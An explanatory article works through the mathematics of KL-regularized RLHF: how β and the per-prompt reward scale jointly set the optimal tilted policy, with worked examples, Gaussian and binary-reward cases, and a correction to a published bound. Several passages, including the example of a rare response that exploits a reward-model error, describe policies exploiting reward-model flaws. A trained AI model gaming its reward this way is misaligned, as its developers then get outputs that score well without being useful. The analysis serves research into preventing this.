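# How the scale of the reward on each prompt sets the strength of KL regularization in RLHF

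## Rewards, the reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model that already writes fluent answers. Developers score the model's new answers with a number, called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Too much adjustment damages the model, so most versions of RLHF subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from its starting point. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient, β. Developers use much the same method to train models on mathematics and code, where a program rather than a human checks the answers.

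The reward and the KL penalty are terms in the same sum, so how much a given β restrains the model depends on the scale of the rewards. Developers usually pick one β for a whole training run, but rewards may differ a great deal between answers to one prompt and hardly at all between answers to another. The same β then makes the penalty weak relative to the reward on the first prompt and strong on the second.

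### The model and its reference

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses this to treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions with certain probabilities. Here the action is a complete response, and π(y|x) is the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x. For each prompt these probabilities sum to one, so a language model defines a separate distribution over responses for each prompt.

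The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model that training starts from (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). In RLHF, that model has typically gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, though it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. The policy π agrees with π_ref on every prompt at the first step, and training then changes only π.

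### Two sources of reward

Human comparisons are the older source of reward. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons and trained a reward model r(x, y) on the labelers' choices. The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt x and a response y.

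Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. (The letter σ with a prompt as subscript will mean something else below.) Put another way, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places this in a wider family of random-utility models: every response has a hidden reward, random noise blurs it, and the labeler picks whichever response comes out ahead. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula results. To fit the reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) averaged over the data, where y_w is the response the labeler preferred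 and y_l the other one.

This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 2 and the other response 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. Adding 100 to both rewards changes neither the probability nor the loss. Comparisons therefore don't determine the general level of reward on a prompt. They also don't determine how the levels on two prompts relate, because labelers never compare responses to different prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) formally defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting the reward model's outputs so that the human-written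 summaries in their dataset scored zero on average.

Doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, by contrast, raises the predicted probability to σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and lowers the loss to about 0.13. Under Bradley–Terry, then, the size of a reward gap measures how lopsided the labelers' choices are. A gap of 1 corresponds to labelers choosing the better answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 to about 98%.

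The second source of reward is an automatic check, and training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and tests that execute the model's code as the usual kinds. A typical scheme, which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This scheme uses no preference model, and it fixes the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers at 1 on every prompt. The difference between the two sources matters little for the theory at first, because the standard KL-regularized objective has the same form for both and only the origin of r differs, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

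### KL divergence

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

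Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a good one and a bad one, and let the reference policy give them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

A smaller move, to probabilities of 0.2 for the good response and 0.8 for the bad one, gives a KL divergence of only 0.044 nats. Moving all the way, so that the policy always gives the good response, gives ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. The KL divergence therefore grows slowly at first and faster as the policy moves further from the reference.

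The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the even-split example gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. RLHF almost always uses the version above, with the trained policy first, which the literature often calls the reverse KL. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this value becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability where the reference model put little. Because summing over every possible response is infeasible, developers sample responses from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

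### The objective and what the penalty is for

The pieces combine into the KL-regularized objective. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

where the outer average runs over the prompts in the training set. Ziegler and colleagues put it into practice by replacing the reward of each sampled response with r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average is the expression above, and then running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the modified reward. The optimum also has a closed form, the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

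The coefficient β is the amount of expected reward a policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. With β = 1, a policy that moves half a nat from the reference on some prompt has to gain half a unit of expected reward there to offset the penalty. Reward units vary with the reward model or checker, so how strongly a given β regularizes the policy depends on the reward scale.

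Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few responses. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that plain reward maximization is a flawed objective for language models because it leads to the same kind of collapse onto a few responses.

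The best early evidence for the second reason comes from Stiennon and colleagues. They trained several policies against one reward model, using different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference, the reward model kept predicting gains but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A reward model is trained on a limited set of texts, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will find responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

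Too strong a penalty can also hurt performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.04 in training on mathematical reasoning delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of the paper's proposed method. It attributes the gap to the policy staying too close to the base model. By contrast, *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe that includes correctness rewards, reports that lower values of β let the model drift further, and that more drift usually went with lower average benchmark scores, although in one comparison the run with the largest divergence had the highest average.

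The right strength of KL regularization seems to depend on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, states that different domains benefited from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all could work better. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi's K2 and K3 models have no KL penalty toward a reference. He adds that in his own group's work on terminal agents, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. He thinks correctness rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. When β = 0, there is no penalty for the reward scale to strengthen or weaken. Still, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

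### One β, many reward spreads

Where the penalty is present, β is normally a single number for all prompts, though it can change during training. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they used a controller to adjust it. If the measured divergence was 10% above a target, the controller raised β by 1%; if it was below, the controller lowered β, and no single step could exceed 2%. The controller steers the average divergence over prompts, so at any moment β is still the same for every prompt. According to Lambert, developers who keep the penalty have since moved back to a small fixed value, and he cites 0.05 in one current open-source codebase.

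The scale of the rewards, by contrast, varies between prompts. The reward spread σ_x is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference policy's responses to prompt x. Ziegler and colleagues standardized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, but over all prompts and responses pooled together, so the spread could still differ greatly between prompts. For example, two equally common prompts with the same mean reward and spreads of 0.2 and 1.4 have a pooled variance of exactly 1, although one spread is seven times the other. The spread of correctness rewards also varies between prompts, because it depends on how often the reference policy answers each prompt correctly.

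In a small example, prompts A and B each have two possible responses, one better than the other. The reference policy gives the better response probability 0.1 on both prompts. The reward gap between the two responses is 1 on A and 4 on B, and β is 1.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of the better response | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward gap | 1 | 4 |
| Reward spread σ_x | 0.3 | 1.2 |
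| KL coefficient β | 1 | 1 |

If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model, labelers have a clear but far from unanimous preference on A and a nearly unanimous one on B. The reference policy assigns the same probabilities on both prompts, so any given move away from it incurs the same KL penalty on both. Moving to even odds adds 0.511 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.511 units of reward at β = 1, and makes the better response more likely by 0.4. This raises expected reward by 0.4 units on A, which is less than the penalty, and by 1.6 units on B, which is more than three times the penalty.

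## Why an offset cancels and a scale factor does not

Stopping at even odds on prompts A and B was arbitrary. The KL-regularized objective has an exact optimum on each prompt, and the formula for that optimum shows which changes to the rewards affect how far the policy should move.

### The best policy on one prompt

For a single prompt x, the objective is

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

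Rafailov and colleagues find its maximum by turning the whole expression into one KL divergence. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The term in square brackets isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to one. Let Z(x) be their sum. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, π*:

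Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the bracket with Z(x) π*(y|x) leaves

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy on this prompt. It is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, meaning it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The full training objective averages J_x over prompts. If the policy can change on one prompt without changing on any other, the best overall policy uses π* on every prompt.

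Suppose the two responses on prompt A have rewards 1 and 0, with β = 1. The objective is 0.1 at the reference policy, −0.011 at a policy that gives each response probability 0.5, and log Z ≈ 0.159 at the optimal policy.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximizing under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to one). The derivation shows that at π*, the penalized reward r − β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

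Nobody computes π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that practical algorithms optimize approximations to this objective. The formula therefore describes the target of training, and the trained policy may differ from it.

Z(x) drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the optimum in this form:

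log( π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) ) = log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

The log-odds between two responses shift by their reward difference divided by β. In this example β is 1, and the reference odds of the better response are 1 to 9 on both prompts. On prompt A the reward gap is 1, so the odds are multiplied by e ≈ 2.72 and become 2.72 to 9. The probability of the better response rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. On prompt B the gap is 4, so the odds are multiplied by e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and become 54.6 to 9, and the probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.86.

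### Adding a constant

Suppose every response to prompt x gets an extra reward b_x, which can differ between prompts. This multiplies each weight exp(r/β) by exp(b_x/β). Z(x) is a sum of these weights times reference probabilities, so it is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). The same result follows more directly from the objective. Because probabilities sum to one, the offset adds b_x to J_x for every policy, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

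Adding 100 to both rewards on prompt B makes them 104 and 100. The gap is still 4, so the best policy still gives the better response probability 0.86. A bonus that only some responses receive, such as one for short answers, is not an offset and changes the optimum.

This cancellation has a well-known practical use. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

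The last term is an offset, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on reward differences. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore express the probability of each human choice through the policy alone, without computing Z(x). Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), fits the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to train on partial rankings of programs. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

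Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for a given β and reference policy, each family of reward functions that differ only by an offset on each prompt contains exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref). The optimal policy therefore determines the rewards up to an offset on each prompt, but only if β is known. For example, the policy with probability 0.86 on prompt B is optimal for a reward gap of 4 at β = 1 and also for a gap of 40 at β = 10.

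### Multiplying by a factor

Multiplying all rewards on prompt x by a positive number c_x changes the weights to exp(c_x r/β), which equals exp(r/(β/c_x)). The optimum is therefore the policy that the original rewards would give with the effective coefficient β_eff(x) = β/c_x. The factor doesn't cancel because it multiplies the reward in the exponent, which changes the ratio between the weights of responses with different rewards.

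Dividing prompt B's rewards by 4 has the same effect as raising its β from 1 to 4:

| Case | Rewards (better, worse) | β | Gap divided by β | Best probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Prompt B | 4, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Prompt B, 100 added | 104, 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Prompt B, rewards divided by 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Prompt B, β raised to 4 | 4, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.23 |

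Some papers use this equivalence to simplify their notation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* sets β to 1 and absorbs it into the reward. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) also leaves the KL term without a coefficient, but it puts an explicit weight w on the reward difference in the log-odds, where w corresponds to 1/β.

Periodically resetting the reference policy also acts like a scale factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers training to the optimum, making the result the new reference, and training again on the same rewards. Each round adds another r/β to the log-odds, so k rounds end at the optimum for β/k. On prompt A, successive rounds would take the better response from 0.1 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86, and the fourth round ends where a single round on prompt B does. In the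 paper's experiments, resets and a lower β did give equivalent reward-model scores, but resets gave significantly higher true reward, which the formula can't explain. Two procedures with the same optimum can evidently lead to different policies in practice, and the paper looks for the reason in the optimization dynamics.

A factor amplifies whatever the reward favors, good or bad. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward of a response is its own log-probability under the reference model. The optimum is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized, and multiplying the reward by c changes the exponent to 1 + c/β. With the running example's reference probabilities and β = 1, the exponent is 2 and the better response's probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.012, because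 the reference model prefers the worse one. A larger factor would lower it further. This is consistent with the paper's experiments on reasoning tasks, where gains in true reward depended on how well the true reward aligned with this self-reward.

As the factor c_x approaches 0, all the weights approach 1 and the best policy approaches the reference policy. As c_x grows without bound, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities under the reference policy at any c_x. With correctness rewards, the limit for large c_x is therefore the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

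*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limit the filtered model and considers it ideal, since every answer is valid and the valid answers keep the base model's ranking. But it argues that a real network generally can't represent the filtered model, and predicts that a small β will instead drive training toward policies that are easy for a network to represent and that concentrate on fewer and fewer valid answers. A very large reward scale at fixed β should carry the same risk.

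### Penalties other than the reverse KL

The equivalence between scale and coefficient doesn't depend on the exponential formula. Let D be any measure of how far the policy is from the reference on prompt x, as long as D itself doesn't involve the reward. Then

c_x E[r] − β D = c_x ( E[r] − (β/c_x) D )

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes it. We can therefore drop the factor c_x outside the parentheses on that prompt, which leaves the original objective with coefficient β/c_x. Offsets also cancel for any such D, because they add the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

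What does change with D is the shape of the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes this point: the target distribution depends on the type of regularizer as well as on its strength, the reward and the reference model. The forward KL, which puts the reference policy first, is a useful comparison. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on the loss of variety in reasoning strategies during RLVR, derives its optimum as

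π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing top and bottom by β shows that the rewards again matter only through r/β. Solving this for the running example gives the better response a probability of 0.32 on prompt A and 0.78 on prompt B, where the reverse KL gave 0.23 and 0.86. Dividing B's rewards by 4 brings its 0.78 down to 0.32, the same as on A. The log-odds rule, on the other hand, holds only for the reverse KL.

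### When the equivalence holds

The coefficient β must be positive, because without a penalty the reward scale has no effect on the optimum. The formula for π* also requires Z(x) to be finite, which is guaranteed if the rewards are bounded above. Under this formula, any response that the reference policy never produces has zero probability.

The policy must also be able to change on each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. The c_x outside the parentheses then gives prompt x extra weight in that trade-off.

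Finally, the same factor must apply to all responses to the prompt. A nonlinear transformation of the rewards fails this condition even if it preserves their order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats positive linear scaling as a special case within a wider class of order-preserving transformations.

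Suppose a prompt has three responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, and the probabilities become 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. The gap between the lower two rewards is still 1, so the odds between those responses haven't changed, but the gap between the upper two has tripled. The effective coefficient would have to be 1 for the lower pair and 1/3 for the upper pair, so no single coefficient reproduces the change. This problem can't arise if the rewards on a prompt take only two values, as with a correct-or-incorrect check, because there is only one gap and any order-preserving transformation amounts to a factor plus an offset.

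### The unit behind the effective coefficient

The value of c_x in β_eff(x) = β/c_x depends on what counts as an unscaled reward. If it is a reward with a gap of 1 between the better and the worse response, then c_x is 1 on prompt A and 4 on prompt B, and the effective coefficients are 1 and 0.25. If it is a reward with a spread σ_x of 1, then c_x is 0.3 on A and 1.2 on B, and the effective coefficients are 3.3 and 0.83. The coefficient on B is a quarter of that on A in both cases. The two definitions agree on this ratio only because the reference probabilities are the same on both prompts.

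If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry model, one could also argue that they already share a unit, because a given reward gap stands for the same level of labeler agreement on every prompt. In that unit, c_x is 1 on both prompts and the effective coefficient is β. The policy moves further on B because labelers agree more strongly there. So whether one β regularizes B more loosely than A depends on the unit. We can't derive the choice of unit from the arithmetic, because it depends on whether the difference in scale carries information worth keeping.

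Even the Bradley–Terry unit depends on a convention about noise. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) includes an explicit noise scale for the annotators, so that the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference divided by that scale. The coefficient in the DPO loss is then the KL coefficient divided by the noise scale, which the usual formulation sets to 1. If annotators were twice as noisy on some prompt, the same choice frequencies would imply reward gaps twice as large.

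Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise at a known level determine the size of reward differences as well as their order, whereas comparisons without noise leave the scale undetermined. A labeler who always picks the better response does so whether the gap is small or large.

Limiting the range of rewards doesn't determine the unit on each prompt either. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a theoretical study of repeated choice among a fixed set of actions, assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which gives its KL coefficient a definite meaning for the problem as a whole. But rewards on one prompt could span that range while those on another stayed between 0.50 and 0.51.

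### Reward scale as temperature

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about the effect of reward scale before RLHF became common. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced an algorithm for controlling simulated robots that maximizes reward plus a coefficient α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. They called α the temperature but left it out of their equations, since dividing the rewards by α has the same effect. For a finite set of actions, entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

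Haarnoja and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on Ant-v1, a benchmark task with an eight-dimensional action space. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform, failed to exploit the reward signal and performed much worse. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions for lack of exploration. With intermediate scales, it learned faster and reached better final performance. They found that only the reward scale needed tuning, and they set it separately for each task: 5 for Ant-v1 and three other tasks, and 20 and 10 for two versions of a humanoid task.

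Skalse and colleagues later proved that only two kinds of reward change leave entropy-regularized policies unchanged at a fixed temperature. Potential shaping adds a value that depends only on the state after an action and subtracts one that depends only on the state before it. The other kind redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Scaling the reward is neither of these. When the only action is to write a complete response, with no randomness afterwards, potential shaping reduces to a separate offset for each prompt and redistribution has no effect. The result also covers the KL penalty, because adding β log π_ref to the reward turns an entropy bonus of weight β into a KL penalty toward π_ref.

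In the Ant-v1 test, the same factor multiplied every reward in the task, so changing the temperature by that factor would have undone it completely. Changing β can't undo a factor that varies by prompt, because it multiplies every effective coefficient by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. In the running example, raising β to 4 lowers the probability of the better response to 0.23 on prompt B, but it also lowers it from 0.23 to 0.12 on prompt A. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the probability to 0.86 on A and above 0.99999 on B. Giving the two prompts the same optimum requires either different rewards or a separate β for each prompt, which a developer might base on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

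## How far each prompt moves from the reference

The optimal policy shifts the log-odds between two responses by their reward difference divided by β, so it moves further from the reference on prompts where rewards differ more. The distance depends on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy and is simplest to calculate when that distribution is Gaussian.

### Gaussian rewards

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to prompt x follow a bell curve with mean m_x and standard deviation σ_x. This can't be exactly true of a finite set of responses, but it can be a good approximation when there are very many. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizes. Since this weight depends on the response only through its reward, it is enough to follow the distribution of rewards, whose new density is proportional to

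exp(−(r − m_x)² / (2σ_x²)) × exp(r/β)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(r − m_x − σ_x²/β)² / (2σ_x²)). The result is a bell curve of the same width whose center, the mean reward, is higher by σ_x²/β.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π*/π_ref), which equals r/β − log Z(x), over responses from the optimal policy. For Gaussian rewards, log Z(x) is m_x/β + σ_x²/(2β²), and the average of r/β is m_x/β + σ_x²/β². Subtracting one from the other gives

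KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = σ_x² / (2β²)

Doubling the reward spread therefore quadruples the KL divergence. With β = 1, the policy moves 0.125 nats from the reference and gains 0.25 units of reward on a prompt with a spread of 0.5. On a prompt with a spread of 2, it moves 2 nats and gains 4 units. The penalty, β times the KL divergence, equals half the reward gain on both prompts.

No other policy gains more reward for the same divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, every policy satisfies

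gain in mean reward ≤ √(2σ² KL)

When rewards are exactly Gaussian, σ in the bound is the reward spread, and the optimal policy meets the bound with equality. Earlier experiments had found the same square-root relation between KL divergence and reward. Mroueh's result shows that this relation comes from the reward distribution under the reference policy, so no training algorithm can exceed the bound.

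The Gaussian formula becomes inaccurate at the small coefficients common in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, tuned one coefficient for the whole run and got the best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. With β = 0.02 and a reward spread of 1, the formula predicts a mean reward 50 standard deviations above its starting point and a KL divergence of 1,250 nats. There are probably no responses with rewards that high, so the actual optimum must be much closer to the reference.

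### Why the standard deviation is not enough

The general formula uses the logarithm of Z(x) as a function of t = 1/β. Physicists call this the log-partition function. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, exponentially tilted distributions were familiar in statistical physics and control theory long before researchers applied them to language models. With the mean reward removed, the function is

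K_x(t) = log E_ref[ exp(t (r − m_x)) ]

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Its derivative K_x′(t) is the gain in mean reward at the optimum for β = 1/t, and the KL divergence is t K_x′(t) − K_x(t). Expanding both in powers of 1/β gives

gain = σ_x²/β + κ₃/(2β²) + κ₄/(6β³) + …

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = σ_x²/(2β²) + κ₃/(3β³) + κ₄/(8β⁴) + …

The coefficients are the cumulants of the reward. The second is the variance σ_x². The third, κ₃, is the average of (r − m_x)³ and measures skew. The fourth, κ₄, is the average of (r − m_x)⁴ minus 3σ_x⁴ and reflects how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian, all cumulants after the second are zero. For any distribution with a finite Z(x) near t = 0, the variance term dominates when β is large compared with the differences in reward. At smaller β, the later terms matter too.

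The divergence can also be written as an integral:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀^(1/β) s Var_s(r) ds

where Var_s(r) is the variance of the reward under the policy that is optimal for β = 1/s. The reward spread σ_x gives only the starting value of this variance. For Gaussian rewards it stays constant as the tilt increases. For bounded rewards it eventually shrinks, because the policy concentrates on responses near the maximum. If high rewards are rare, it grows at first.

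Skew alone can change the distance from the reference more than tenfold. Prompt B from the earlier example has a reward gap of 4 and a probability of 0.1 for the better response, which gives a spread of 1.2. With β = 1, its optimum is 1.58 nats from the reference. If the better response instead had a probability of 0.9, the spread would still be 1.2, but the optimum would be only 0.095 nats away because the reference policy would already favor that response. The Gaussian formula gives 0.72 nats in both cases.

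The optimal policy moves further from the reference when the rewards have a long upper tail. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution with a spread of 1, the KL divergence is 0.31 nats at β = 2, against 0.125 for a Gaussian, and 7.6 nats at β = 1.1, against 0.41. At β = 1 or below, Z(x) is infinite and there is no optimal policy. For tails of this kind, Mroueh's bound has a second term proportional to the KL divergence, so the possible gain in reward grows faster than the square root of the divergence.

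For tails heavier than exponential, Z(x) is infinite at every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The paper also measures the tails of existing reward models and finds them consistent with light-tailed error, but warns that future sources of reward may behave differently.

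A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its Z(x) is finite, but the risk remains in a milder form. Suppose one response in a million exploits an error in the reward model and scores 20 points above all the others, which have equal scores. The reward spread is only 0.02, and a few hundred sampled responses would probably show no spread at all. At β = 1, the Gaussian formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, but the optimal policy gives the faulty response 99.8% of the time and has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference.

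### Correct-or-incorrect rewards

For rewards of 0 and 1, everything follows from the reference policy's success rate p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the success rate μ of the optimal policy and its KL divergence from the reference:

μ = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β))

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

As β falls toward zero, μ approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches −log p, the divergence of the filtered model. This upper limit is 2.30 nats for a prompt the reference policy solves one time in ten and 0.105 nats for one it solves nine times in ten.

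If the two rewards are not 0 and 1, only the gap between them matters, and it replaces the 1 in 1/β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the normalizer, β log Z(x), for any two rewards and notes that an estimate of the success rate is enough to compute it. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap, which has the same effect as halving β. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, this change raises the KL divergence from 0.11 to 0.33 nats.

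The same β can produce very different success rates, depending on the starting rate. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaching a success rate of 0.9 requires a β of about 0.23 from a starting rate of 0.1 and about 0.45 from a starting rate of 0.5. With β fixed at 0.23, a prompt that starts at 0.01 ends at about 0.45, and one that starts at 0.001 ends below 0.08. The paper argues that β, unlike a target success rate, has no transparent meaning.

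### An approximation stated as a bound

Reward variance also appears in a proposal for choosing training problems. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a model can learn from a prompt by the KL divergence between the reference policy and the optimal policy. They put the reference policy first, which is the opposite direction from the penalty. They call this the reverse KL, a name that most of the RLHF literature uses for the penalty's direction. For 0/1 rewards the exact value is

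KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues state that the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the reference on a prompt is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. This lower bound is largest at p = 0.5, so they conclude that prompts of intermediate difficulty provide the strongest learning signal.

The inequality is false in general. At a success rate of p = 0.5, the exact value simplifies to log cosh(1/(2β)), and the claimed lower bound is 1/(8β²). Since log cosh u is less than u²/2 for every nonzero u, the exact value is below the bound at every β. The inequality also fails at every β for success rates between 0.5 and 1, because tilting toward correct answers then only reduces the variance. For success rates below 0.5, it holds when β is large and fails when β is small. At p = 0.1, it fails when β is below about 0.059.

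The error comes from the last step of the proof, where Bae and colleagues assume that 1/β is much smaller than 1, expand in powers of 1/β, and drop the terms of third order and above. Those terms can be negative, so the result is an approximation for small rewards, not a bound. The table compares this approximation with the exact divergence in both directions.

| p | β | Optimal success rate | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π*) | p(1 − p)/(2β²) |
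|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 6.70 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 4.31 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.999995 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 4.5 |

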